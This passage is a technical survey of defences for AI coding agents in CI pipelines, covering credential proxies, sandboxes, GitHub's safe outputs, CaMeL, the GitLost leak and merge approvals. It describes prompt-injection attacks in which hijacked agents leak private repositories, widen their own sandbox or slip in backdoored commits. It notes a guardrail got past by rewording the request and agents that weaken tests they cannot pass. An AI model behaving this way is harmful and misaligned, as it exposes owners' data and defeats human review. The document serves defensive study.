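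GitHub uses two such brokers. The model proxy adds the model key to requests after they leave the agent's container, and the gateway holds the credentials for the agent's tools. GitHub warns that the model proxy does not authenticate callers inside the container. A hostile test script could therefore send its own requests to the model and increase the owner's bill, but it could not steal the key.

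The gateway also filters what the agent reads from GitHub. For public repositories, by default it passes on only content from owners, members and collaborators. An agent that sorts strangers' bug reports would probably need a less strict setting. Files in the checked-out repository do not pass through the gateway, so this filter cannot remove a hostile instruction file from an unmerged branch.

In Claude Code's cloud sessions, git inside the virtual machine has a credential that works only for that session. A proxy outside the machine verifies it and substitutes the user's real GitHub token. The proxy allows GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session, and it rejects branch deletions and tag pushes. It also blocks GitHub's GraphQL API, which disables some common command-line operations on issues and pull requests. For other services, the owner can store a key that a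 second proxy attaches to requests after they leave the machine.

These proxies prevent theft of the token, but the agent can still use the token's permissions through them. *Beyond permission prompts* describes Anthropic's original design, in which the proxy checked that each push went to the configured branch. The current proxy no longer limits which branches a session can update and relies instead on the repository's protection rules. Anthropic states that a rule does not block a session if the user's access can bypass it. If a maintainer with bypass rights starts a session, the agent may therefore be able to change the release branch.

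Codex's setup-only secrets work without a proxy. Codex checks out the repository, runs the setup script with secrets and internet access, and removes the secrets before the agent starts. If the setup script installs a malicious dependency or runs code from the branch, that code can read the secrets and send them elsewhere before Codex removes them. A secret that the script writes to a file may also remain after the removal.

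Setup-only secrets are also unavailable to programs that need a key while they run. In the forum thread *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a user says his Python code calls several language models and needs their keys for as long as the container runs. A credential proxy can let such a program use a service without seeing the key, but an attacker's code in the container can then call the same service through the proxy.

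### Lifetime and logs

Discarding the environment after each task, as GitHub normally does with a job's virtual machine, removes any program or file that an attacker has left in it. But the vendors of hosted agents keep some state to save time. Codex stores the container's state after setup for up to 12 hours, and on business plans everyone with access to the environment shares that stored state. A malicious package installed during setup could therefore reach several colleagues' tasks. Claude Code pauses an idle virtual machine and keeps its files for when the user returns, so hostile files can survive until Anthropic reclaims the machine.

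Discarding the environment also destroys evidence, so GitHub records activity at each boundary. The firewall logs network destinations, the model proxy logs details of requests and responses, and the gateway logs tool calls. GitHub also records events inside the agent's container, such as access to environment variables. If an attacker takes over the container, the logs kept outside it are more reliable. These logs help investigators reconstruct an attack, and GitHub plans to use the same logging points to add further controls on the flow of information.

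### The agent must not set its own boundary

In early versions of Codex's command-line program, the model could supply the folder in which the sandbox let commands write. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), an entry in the company's vulnerability database, explains that Codex could treat a working directory generated by the model as the writable area, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session. A hijacked model could widen its own sandbox this way and write files or run commands anywhere the user could. The flaw did not affect the block on network access. OpenAI fixed it in version 0.39.0 by basing the boundary on the folder the user had chosen.

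When a command fails because of Claude Code's sandbox, the model can retry it outside the sandbox if the user approves. This lets work continue when a tool is incompatible with the sandbox, but it leaves the decision to a person who sees only a command and a prompt. Administrators can disable the option.

A repository can also change what the sandbox permits. Claude Code combines the lists of permitted paths from several settings files, including one that can come from the project's repository. That file can add readable paths unless an administrator allows only those in centrally managed settings. The sandbox rules for an untrusted repository should come from outside it.

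### Code that runs before the agent starts

Some tools run code from a repository as soon as they open it. A project can contain hooks, MCP server definitions and plugin lists for Claude Code, and a cloud session takes all of them from its copy of the repository, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. The session installs the plugins when it starts. On a developer's machine, Claude Code first asks whether the user trusts the folder, but only in interactive sessions. The model's resistance to prompt injection doesn't help here, because this code can run before the model has read anything.

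Git has a similar weakness. A repository's configuration can name programs that git runs during routine operations, and a harness may call git just to check which files have changed. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) cites one disclosure of this weakness in seven coding agents. In a related flaw in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, git accepted a nested folder as a repository and applied the configuration inside it.

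The sandbox therefore has to be in place before any tool opens the repository. It should enclose the checkout, dependency installation and harness startup, as well as the commands the model issues later. Codex's cloud setup phase runs inside a container, which protects the host, but anything the setup script runs can read the secrets in that container.

### When a path leads to a different file

Sandbox rules usually refer to files by path, but the operating system acts on whatever file the path leads to at that moment. A rule that protects a password file fails if a program can reach the same file through a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another path. In July 2026 the security company Wiz disclosed that six coding assistants had written through such links to files in the user's home directory. The approval dialogs showed the name of the link, so the user did not see which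 file the assistant would actually change.

Commey finds the same gap between name and object in command filters, git configuration and human approvals. His remedy, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, is to identify the actual object, decide whether to allow the action, and then act only on that object. He built a macOS prototype with 3,164 lines of trusted code, excluding outside libraries.

The design resembles OpenSSH's monitor and child. The agent runs in a sandbox, called a cell, where it cannot read the project's contents, open a network connection or start another program. It can only send signed requests to a broker. When the agent asks for a file, the broker follows any links, notes the file's inode number (the file system's identifier for it) and applies the rules to the resulting path. It then opens the file by walking down from the project folder one directory at a time, refusing any links.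 Before reading the file, it checks that the inode number still matches.

Programs the broker starts run in a second sandbox, generated from the same path rules, where they cannot use the network or start other programs. If an action needs a person's approval, the broker ties that approval to the cell, the exact request and the object behind it. For a git commit, it also records the staged content, so the agent cannot add a file after the reviewer approves. Each approval works once and expires after ten minutes.

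Commey tested the prototype with 74 scripted attacks and checked whether each succeeded, for instance by looking for a marked secret in a server's log. He compared the prototype with simpler defences, including a command sandbox modelled on those in commercial agents. To measure overhead, he ran 46 ordinary operations and seven longer workflows, with a simulated reviewer that approved every request.

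| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded (of 74) | Attacks held for a person | Operations completed (of 46) | Workflows completed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| List of permitted tools | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| List plus command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Broker, with the agent's own process unconfined | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
| Full design | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

The command sandbox did poorly partly because it confined only the commands, so the agent's own process could still act directly. It also let those commands read any file. Ten of the 74 attacks reproduced the mechanisms of publicly disclosed incidents. Six of these ten succeeded against the command sandbox, while the full design blocked seven and held three for review. Two of the 74 attacks beat the full design by disguising a secret and sending it to a permitted server. One encoded the secret, and the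 other split it.

Commey also removed defences to see which ones mattered. Without required human approval, 18 more attacks succeeded, and 10 more succeeded when the agent's own process ran unconfined. Another 5 succeeded when files were judged by the requested name instead of the actual object, and 2 more when approvals did not take the object into account. Most of the improvement therefore came from older methods, confinement and human review, although the proportions depend on which attacks Commey chose to write.

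Binding decisions to objects is also hard to get right. While building the test suite and reviewing his code, Commey found eight flaws in his own system, seven of which were gaps between a name and the object it referred to. In one, a reviewer approved reading a harmless certificate through a link. The agent then pointed the link at a password file, and the approval still worked.

The system adds little delay. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, mostly to write a record that prevents an attacker from replaying it, and the measured programs took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer. The lost functions are a bigger obstacle. The three failed workflows needed a build that starts other programs, a Python virtual environment, and a common shortcut for committing changed files. Many builds start other programs, so blocking that alone would exclude many projects.

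The prototype has no Linux version, which rules it out for most pipelines. Landlock, Linux's comparable sandboxing feature, cannot block particular files inside a directory it permits. An unattended pipeline also has nobody to answer the requests the broker holds for review. Commey tested one small Python project with scripted requests instead of a working agent, and he wrote both the attacks and the defence.

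His rules also have to list the kinds of files that other tools will later run, such as editor tasks and agent hooks, and someone has to extend the list when a new tool appears. Tests and build scripts cannot go on the list because an agent that fixes bugs must be free to edit them, but they run outside the sandbox the next time a developer or a pipeline builds the project.

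## What the sandbox may hand to the privileged side

A coding agent without credentials is useful only if its work can leave the sandbox. It may deliver a label, a comment or a patch, and an attacker who took over the agent through something it read can shape any of these. The damage depends on which kinds of output the privileged side accepts and what it does with them.

### How a request passes through safe outputs

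In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent hands over its requests through a mechanism called "safe outputs". The owners list in the workflow file which kinds of change the agent may request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the agent has no permission to make these changes itself. For an agent that sorts new bug reports, the process runs as follows.

1. The agent reads a report and calls a tool for the change it wants, such as adding a label. It fills in named fields, for example the name of the label.
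2. A server in a separate container checks that the fields have the right form. This server cannot reach GitHub's API. It writes each valid request as one line in a file and returns an identifier, which confirms only that it recorded the request.
3. After the agent exits, the pipeline uploads the file to GitHub's storage for that run.
4. A separate job downloads the file. It checks how many requests of each kind the agent made and which issue or pull request each one would change, and it removes disallowed content from any text.
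5. The job carries out the requests that pass, using a token with only the permissions they need. A job that creates issues, for instance, can write to issues but not to pull requests.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, makes the stored file the only permitted channel between the agent and the privileged job. It rules out environment variables, network connections and shared file systems, because stored files leave an audit record and make tampering evident. Buffering the requests also prevents the agent from trying a change, seeing the result and adjusting its next attempt within the same run. The job skips any request that depends on a failed one, but it does not undo changes that have already succeeded.

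The checks on form, number and target are deterministic. An ordinary program applies a fixed rule, which no wording in the request can override. The content filter is also deterministic, but it works by matching patterns. It can remove a link to an unlisted domain or a string that looks like a credential, but it cannot recognise a false statement or a confidential paragraph in plain English.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a further check, a threat-detection job that runs after the agent and before any change takes effect. The job uses a language model to look for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets or malicious code in the agent's output, including any patch. If the model reports a threat, the agent's requests do not run. The model can notice a suspicious patch that matches no known pattern. But it also has to read text that an attacker may have written, so its verdict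 is no more reliable than an agent's refusal and should supplement the fixed checks.

GitHub acknowledges that a hijacked agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within the configured limits. Its answer is to monitor workflows, look for anomalies and review them periodically, all of which happen after the content is public.

### Labels, comments and patches

Those limits leave greatly different amounts of room for different kinds of request. Suppose a project has twenty labels, and its owners let the agent apply up to three to each new bug report. The agent can choose no label (1 way), one (20 ways), two (190) or three (1,140), which makes 1,351 possible requests. Each request therefore conveys at most log₂ 1,351, or about 10.4, bits of information. A short program can check every label against the list, and the owners can work out beforehand the worst that any request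 could do. If the worst outcome is a bug report in the wrong queue, they can let the agent run unattended.

This assumes the agent can label only the report that started it. If it could pick any of 500 open issues, it would have 675,500 possible requests, or about 19.4 bits. A program could still check each request, but a stranger could use the agent to relabel other people's reports. GitHub's specification therefore takes the target from the event that started the workflow unless the owners explicitly allow the agent to choose.

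The calculation also depends on labels being used only for sorting. In some projects, a workflow runs for an outsider only after a maintainer has applied a certain label, and Wang and colleagues count this requirement among the effective guards. If the agent's list includes that label, an attacker who controls the agent can apply it and get the workflow to run without a maintainer's approval. Owners should leave out any label that serves as approval for another workflow.

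Nobody can write such a list for a 200-line patch. At 40 characters per line and 95 printable characters, there are 95 to the power of 8,000 possible texts, equivalent to about 52,600 bits. Most are not working programs, but far too many are to list the acceptable ones. Unlike a label, the patch is also code that the pipeline or a user will later run, and a single changed line can be enough for a backdoor. Tests catch many honest mistakes, but an attacker can write code that passes them.

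A narrow hand-over therefore limits risk well for triage but poorly for code changes. For a patch, the structured request mainly ensures that the agent proposes the change instead of making it, so the safety of the change depends on whoever reviews it before the merge.

Comments fall in between. Nothing executes them, but they can carry a lot of text. GitHub accepts up to 65,000 characters in the body of an issue that an agent creates, so a limit of one issue per run prevents a flood of spam but still leaves room for an entire source file.

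The name "safe outputs" covers all these kinds of request and some stronger ones.

| Request | Default limit per run | What a hijacked agent could do within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Add labels | 5 calls | Sort reports wrongly |
| Post a comment | 1 | Publish text that it has read |
| Start another workflow in the repository | 3 | Choose the inputs of a job that may have more privileges |
| Approve a waiting workflow run | 1 | Let a stranger's code run in the pipeline |
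| Open a pull request | 1 | Propose malicious code |
| Merge a pull request (experimental) | 1 | Add code to the release branch, if the project's policy checks pass |

If the owners configure none of these, GitHub lets the agent create one issue per run. Owners must opt in to the stronger requests, some of which remove a protection that depends on a person. The request in the fourth row, for example, lets the agent approve an outsider's workflow run in the maintainer's place. Since an attacker may need only one such request, a default limit of one does little to contain the risk.

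### When a later script trusts the agent's answer

Owners can separate the jobs correctly and still lose the benefit through a few lines of script. In the pattern that Wang and colleagues call prompt-to-script, a stranger's text enters a prompt, the model returns an answer, and a later script acts on that answer as if it came from the owners. An attacker who can steer the model can also steer its answer, even if the answer looks like clean data.

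The issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository had this fault even though its two jobs were already separate. In the simplified version that Wang and colleagues print, any GitHub user could start the first job. Its prompt asked for labels in JSON, and the workflow passed Codex's final message unchanged to the second job.

The second job took the issue number from GitHub's record of the event, so Codex could not redirect the labels to another issue. But nothing checked the labels against a list of permitted ones, and only the prompt specified JSON. Splitting a workflow into two jobs can keep the write token away from the agent, but the second job must still check what it receives. Checking each label against a fixed list would have limited the hand-over to the small set of requests calculated above. OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report. A larger exploit began with the same labeller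 and is described below among the attacks that crossed the split.

Google's example workflow for its Gemini agent had the opposite gap. Its second job validated the labels but used the issue number from the agent's answer without checking it. A malicious issue could therefore make the workflow relabel an unrelated issue or pull request. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows in other projects that had adopted this example or a close variant. Google corrected the example after they reported the problem. Checking one field of a request doesn't stop an attacker from using another, and a field is safest if the agent doesn't supply it at all.

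The consequences were worse in GitHub's own template for summarising new issues. That workflow asked a model for a one-paragraph summary and inserted it into a shell command before the shell parsed the command. The shell could then run part of the summary as commands, in a job that had permission to write to issues. In late February 2026 GitHub changed the template to pass the summary as a variable, which the shell treats as plain text. Projects seldom revisit a template after copying it, and 93 of the 519 workflows that the researchers' program flagged still had the old version.

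Of the 496 workflows that Wang and colleagues confirmed as exploitable, 391 let an attacker influence a write or another API operation on GitHub, and 307 caused shell commands or tools to run; some did both. Four other scanners each found between 66 and 78 of the 496, and none of the 419 prompt-to-script cases, because they stopped following the attacker's text once it reached the prompt. The comparison favours the researchers' own program, since the 496 cases come from its reports. They also chose to give the two general-purpose scanners no rules about model output, saying this would have meant rebuilding their own method inside those scanners.

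Their program instead assumes that a stranger who can influence any part of a prompt can influence everything the model returns. This overstates the danger in many cases, but the rule is also sound for the privileged side, which cannot tell whether an answer was steered.

Wang and colleagues recommend that developers of agent actions offer constrained outputs, such as a validated set of labels, instead of free text. They also suggest giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's text out of the owners' instructions, but the model still reads it. It may lower the rate of successful injections, but the output still needs the same checks.

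### Keeping hostile text away from the model that decides

Another approach splits the work between two models, so that the one choosing the actions never reads untrusted text. Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

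When a maintainer asks for a summary of a new issue, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the issue, have the quarantined model summarise it, and display the result. The controller stores the summary under a name such as "$VAR1", and the privileged model sees only that name. A hostile instruction in the issue can corrupt the summary, but it cannot make the privileged model call another tool. Willison lets the controller show the privileged model an answer only if the controller can verify it, such as a category from a fixed list. This permits an issue label but not a patch.

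Willison acknowledged that the pattern makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also leaves a security gap that *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) aims to close. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Without reading the notes, the privileged model can correctly plan to find the address and the document, then send the document to Bob. But if an attacker has altered the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document to the wrong person even though the plan was correct.

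The CaMeL system has the privileged model write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy, without involving a language model. For example, a policy could make the interpreter refuse to send a document to anyone who doesn't already have access to it.

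The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo with provable security. A revision later that year raised the figure to 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Both figures are now dated because they come from 2025 models. AgentDojo also tests chores such as handling email, making payments and booking travel, so we can't tell from these results how much coding work an agent could still do under CaMeL. "Provable" refers to the interpreter's enforcement of the policies, and someone still has to write policies that forbid the right things.

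CaMeL protects the agent's choice of actions, but it doesn't guarantee that the code an agent writes is safe. If the same design were used to fix a bug, the privileged model would plan to read the issue, have the quarantined model write a patch, and open a pull request. A hostile issue couldn't add a step that publishes a release, but it could influence the patch, because the quarantined model reads the issue before writing the code. The plan would then pass the patch along like any other value. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude this sort of attack from their claims, giving the example of an injected email that makes the assistant summarize it falsely without changing any action or the path of any data.

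The interpreter would correctly record that the patch derives from a stranger's text, but that is true of every patch written in response to a stranger's bug report. Blocking all such patches would stop most of the agent's useful work, but a policy that allowed them would also let the backdoor through. The record is still useful because a policy can use it to send the patch to a human reviewer with a note of what influenced it.

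Fixed plans also work poorly for coding, because an agent often has to read the output of a failing test before it can choose which file to open next. To plan such a task in advance, the privileged model would have to predict that output. If it waits for the output instead, it has to read untrusted text.

### GitLost: a leak through a permitted comment

Besides making a bad change to the project, a hand-over can disclose what the agent has read, even if it makes only changes the owners allowed. In July 2026 Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published an attack of this kind on GitHub Agentic Workflows. *GitLost*, by Noma researcher Sasi Levi, describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. Its agent could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

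Levi opened an issue in a public repository, written as an ordinary request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files from the public repository and a private one, and posted both in a public comment. An outsider would have needed no credentials and no access beyond the ability to open an issue. Levi got past GitHub's guardrails against this by varying the wording until the model complied.

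The fixed checks described earlier would have let the comment through. It was a permitted kind of request, there was only one, and it went to the issue that had started the workflow. The text was an ordinary README, so a filter for links and credentials would have found nothing to remove. The damage came from the agent's read access, which safe outputs did not restrict because they limited only what it could write.

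Limiting the hand-over to labels would have contained this leak almost completely. The comment carried the file in one run, whereas with labels, at 10.4 bits per run, an attacker would need about 6,300 runs to extract a README of 8 kilobytes, even if the agent encoded it perfectly.

Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, whereas Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to the workflow's configuration. The second description fits the facts better, because the token that GitHub creates for a job covers only the job's own repository, so someone must have given this agent wider access. But GitHub's guardrails also failed, and owners who had relied on them would have had no warning.

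The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not yet documented the flaw and that Noma considered it impossible to fix in code. Noma is right that no patch removes the model's susceptibility, but owners can close the leak by narrowing the agent's access. Noma demonstrated the flaw on its own test repositories. In September, Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, wrote that nobody had confirmed a real attack using GitLost.

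Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* had already described a similar attack in May 2025, on agents connected to GitHub's MCP server. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner found that attack, in which an issue in a public repository also led the agent to reveal private information about its user. Willison attributes such leaks to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak.

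Microsoft (2026) began studying AI workflows after it observed injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. Some of the injected text was in HTML comments, which models can read even though browsers don't display them. Microsoft advises treating a workflow that processes untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it also has secrets, tools that read files, or a channel to the outside. Most coding agents meet that description, so the advice is more useful as a reason to check permissions than as a way to identify unusual workflows.

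Noma recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, limiting what they can publish, and sanitising a stranger's text or isolating it from the instructions, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). InfoQ compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs a visitor's input as a database command. Developers largely solved that problem by sending commands and data separately. One reader quoted in the article objects that the comparison fails because an agent is supposed to act on what the user writes. That objection is a reason not to rely on sanitised text, but it doesn't weaken the advice on permissions.

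The most dependable fix is to let the agent read only what its audience may see. If an agent replies in public, its token should cover only that public repository, so that a hijacked comment cannot reveal confidential material from the organisation's other projects. CaMeL's records of permitted readers would allow a finer rule. The private README would carry its list of readers, and the interpreter would block any attempt to post it publicly. Without such tracking, if the agent needs private material to answer a public question, owners can have a person approve each comment before the privileged job posts it.

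## Merging: approving exactly what will be merged

Someone has to judge a patch, unlike a label, which a program can check against a list. On GitHub, owners enforce that judgement with a protected branch, which accepts a change only when it meets conditions they have set. This can fail if the reviewer approves bad code, or if the code that reaches the branch differs from the code the reviewer approved.

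### The conditions on a protected branch

According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, repository owners can require a set number of approving reviews from people with write access, so that collaborators can change a protected branch only through an approved pull request. They can also name "code owners" for particular files and require a code owner's approval for any pull request that changes them. A newer rule lets them set stricter requirements for sensitive paths. In an example from GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026), any change to the authentication files needs two reviews from the security team.

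Owners can also require status checks, such as the project's tests, before a merge. GitHub accepts a skipped check as well as a successful one. Anyone with write access, including a program, can set the result of any check, so a hijacked agent with a write token could mark its own patch as tested. Owners can prevent this by accepting the result only from a chosen GitHub App. The tests are files in the repository, and an agent that can't make a test pass may weaken it instead, so test directories need a code owner too.

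Two pull requests can each pass their tests and still break the software when combined. A merge queue addresses this by testing each pull request on top of the latest version of the branch and the pull requests ahead of it in the queue.

By default, none of these conditions applies to administrators or to an agent using an administrator's token, but the owners can turn on a setting that applies the rules to everyone. *Branch protection rules*, the UK Health Security Agency's standard for its own developers, forbids bypassing the pull request requirement.

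### When an agent writes the change, reviews it, or both

GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, and it extends this rule to people who give tasks to its coding agent, the Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns that their approval of the agent's pull request does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. Otherwise one person could get a change merged alone by having an agent write it. The rule is a problem for a project with a single maintainer, who has no one else to ask.

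GitHub also prevents the cloud agent from approving or merging a pull request, or marking its own draft as ready for review. The agent can push only to a branch created for it, or to the branch of an existing pull request where someone has mentioned it. By default, GitHub treats the agent's changes like an outsider's and holds the pipeline until a person approves the run. This slows the agent down because it can't get test results until the run is approved. In March 2026, GitHub therefore let administrators turn off this approval requirement (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

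These limits apply only to an agent that GitHub can recognise. The author rule compares accounts, so an agent using a maintainer's personal token could approve a stranger's pull request, and GitHub would record a human approval. A workflow may also be able to approve pull requests. GitHub (2022) added a setting that stops workflow approvals from counting, because users could otherwise approve their own changes through automation. At launch, these approvals still counted by default, to avoid breaking existing workflows.

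Until September 2026, Copilot's code reviews were only advice. They can now satisfy the approval requirement, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can allow it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and limit it to certain file paths. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's.

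A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including the Copilot cloud agent. Copilot code review can therefore comment on a patch that the cloud agent wrote, and a button labelled "Fix with Copilot" sends a comment back to the agent. The agent can commit its fix directly to the same pull request. Copilot does not review the new commit unless someone asks or the owners have configured a review of every push.

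GitHub's description of Copilot approvals lists no exception for patches that the cloud agent wrote. If Copilot's approval of such a patch counts toward the required approvals, a project that requires only one could merge a change that no person has read. A person still has to mark the draft pull request as ready and press the merge button, but can do both without opening the code.

A second approval adds less protection if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of hidden backdoors. If their misses are independent, 9% of the backdoors get past both reviewers, but if they always miss the same ones, 30% do. Two agents from one vendor may share a model and may be misled by the same text in the repository, so Copilot's approval of its own patch is a weak second check.

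### Commit A approved, commit B merged

A careful review protects the branch only if GitHub merges the code the reviewer read. Suppose an agent is fixing the date-parsing bug from the opening example.

1. The agent opens a pull request whose latest commit is A.
2. A maintainer reads A, finds it correct and approves the pull request. The maintainer also turns on automatic merging, so that GitHub will merge once the tests finish.
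3. The agent reads a hostile comment and pushes commit B, which adds a backdoor.
4. The tests pass on B, and GitHub merges the branch as it now stands, including B.

The approval was genuine, but it applied to the pull request as a whole, and its contents changed afterwards. GitHub calls such a pull request "hijacked" and offers two optional settings to guard against this.

One setting requires someone other than the person who pushed the latest commit to approve it. The agent could not merge B alone, but the earlier approvals would remain valid, so on a project that requires three approvals, only one reviewer would have to look at B. The other setting cancels approvals when the changes in the pull request no longer match those the reviewer saw. GitHub describes this second setting as safer against hijacking, and UKHSA's standard requires both.

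A separate merging program can apply a stricter rule and merge only if the branch still ends at the commit the maintainer approved. When the maintainer approves A, the privileged side stores A's hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content changes. If the branch now ends at B, the hashes differ and the merge fails. The program must compare the hashes and merge in one operation, or an attacker could push B between the two steps. The rule also cancels the approval when the agent corrects a spelling mistake, and someone then has to review the pull request again.

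The platform's own rules can also separate approvals from the changes they were given for. Before June 2023, a change could reach a protected branch without an approved pull request, because GitHub combined approvals from different pull requests. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced the end of this practice and a new requirement for fresh approval in some cases where the merge base changes. The merge base is the most recent commit that the pull request and its target branch share, and GitHub determines the proposed changes by comparing the pull request with it.

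A merge can also go wrong after every check has passed. On 23 April 2026, a fault in GitHub's merge queue produced incorrect merge commits that undid changes projects had already merged. The fault affected groups of several pull requests in projects that used "squash" merging, which combines a pull request's commits into one. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories and said it could not safely repair every repository automatically.

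No attacker was involved, and the individual changes may all have been sound. Storing the hash of each approved commit would not have caught the fault, because GitHub introduced it later, while creating the merge commit. To detect this kind of error, a project has to compare the merged result with the expected one. If a workflow deploys every merge automatically, the comparison has to happen before deployment.

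### When the approved file stays the same

A commit hash covers every file in the repository, so changing any file changes the hash. Many approvals cover less. For example, a user may permanently allow an agent to run a deployment command, or a program may check only that a workflow file matches the version a reviewer approved. The command or workflow reads other files, and the approval still applies after someone edits them.

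In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) measured how often this happens. Hossen calls the files a run is configured to read its authority set. An approval is sound if it covers every file in that set, and exact if it covers nothing else. Approving one file is therefore sound only when the run reads no other repository file. If a tool loads a whole directory, the approval must also cover the list of files in it, because an attacker could add one.

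Hossen searched GitHub for workflows, policies and other files that delegate part of their work to other files. He traced the references by hand and ended with 20 repositories, whose authority sets contained between 2 and 44 files. He then examined up to 500 past commits in each repository and counted those that changed a file in that repository's authority set.

Of 5,251 commits, 542 changed something the run would read. The approved file itself did not change in 296 of those (54.6%). The table shows how different kinds of standing approval would have performed over this history.

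| What the approval is tied to | Commits that would end it | Commits that change what the run reads but leave the approval standing |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | 0 | 542 |
| The hash of the approved file | 246 | 296 |
| The hashes of the whole authority set | 542 | 0 |
| The hash of the whole commit | 5,251 | 0 |

Tying an approval to the authority set would require renewing it after about one commit in ten. An approval tied to a whole commit expires at the next commit, so it doesn't suit a permission that should last for weeks. It works well for a single merge or deployment, and Hossen recommends it wherever a run can use a fixed commit. A deployment job should therefore check out the approved commit by its hash. If it checks out a branch by name, it gets whatever the branch contains by then, including any changes made after the approval.

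These were ordinary commits, so the 54.6% measures how often the opportunity arises, not how often anyone exploits it. The figure also doesn't describe GitHub as a whole, because Hossen chose repositories where one file delegates to other files. One repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. He resampled the 20 repositories to estimate the uncertainty and got a 95% interval of 35.6% to 70.6%.

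Hossen tried such edits on local copies of two of the projects. In one, the approved workflow runs Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files. He edited one of those files to let the deployed service write to a storage area that it could previously only read. In the other, he changed the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved file accepted both edits, but a check on the authority set rejected them.

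The main difficulty is knowing which files belong in the set. A coding agent seems a natural source because it has read the repository and often writes the description that the user approves. Hossen asked Codex (GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to produce the approval record for four tasks. He ran each task eight times with each agent and excluded two runs in which the agent had read an old reference list.

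The hash was correct in 61 of the 62 remaining records, and 59 covered every file they should have. But for one Terraform deployment, 16 runs from the same starting point produced five different sets of files. Two of Claude Code's records for that task left out every Terraform file, and nothing in the records distinguished these two from the good ones. An approval based on them would have let anyone change the cloud resources.

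The agents were also unreliable at reporting when one file was not enough. They reported this in 44 of 48 runs where it was true, but also in 15 of 16 runs on a task where one file was enough. These results come from only four tasks, and Codex ran with its reasoning effort set to none, so they are better evidence that the errors occur than of how often to expect them.

Hossen concludes that the program enforcing the approval should compute the hash itself and treat the agent's list as a proposal. The program can take the actual list from the deployment tool's record of its inputs, or use one that the project keeps in the repository and reviews like code. Approving whole directories is simpler, but in two of his three multi-file tasks, one relevant file was outside the obvious directories.

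None of this covers material outside the repository. The same approved files may download a new package version or call an outside action that has changed, so owners also need other controls, such as pinned dependencies.

### Approvals that work only once

An approval must cover the right content, and it must also expire after use so that an agent allowed to merge or delete something can't repeat the action later. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, tested single-use approvals together with several other controls.

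In Jing's design, the agent can propose an action but cannot carry it out. A policy program that does not use a language model allows the action, refuses it or asks a person to approve it. Another program, the executor, performs the approved actions, and an auditor reviews the records. The agent cannot write to the policy program or its records.

Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise an operation (for instance, by writing a protected file's path in an unusual form), 31 attacks on the approval itself, and 32 cases that break part of the system to see whether it then refuses to act. He tested eight variants of the system, from no control to the full design. The table gives the five most directly comparable variants. Its attack figures cover the 117 disguised operations that could run.

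| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 100% |
| Fixed rules applied to the command text | 43.6% | 100% |
| Full approval system | 30.8% | 100% |
| The same, with files checked again before running | 30.8% | 100% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |

The last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, comes from the sandbox, which acts on a file's real location regardless of how its path appears in the command. Much of the protection in Commey's file broker likewise came from ordinary confinement.

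Checking the file again before running it did nothing against disguised commands, but it increased the share of attacks using changes made after approval that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Jing's first version checked only the description of the approved action. In tests with a decoy file, two of seven attempts to replace the approved script with another deleted the decoy. After he tied the approval to the script's exact bytes, none of the seven replacement scripts ran.

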